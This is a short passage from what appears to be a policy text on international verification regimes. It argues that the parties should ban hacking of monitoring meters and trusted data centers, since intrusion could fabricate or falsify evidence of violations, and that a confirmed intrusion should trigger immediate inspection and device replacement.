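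The parties should ban all hacking of the monitoring system itself. If a verifying state broke into the meters or the trusted data center, even to check that they worked, the host could claim that the intruder had planted any evidence of a violation. The host could also break in to falsify the readings. The parties should treat a confirmed intrusion as grounds for immediately inspecting and replacing the devices.
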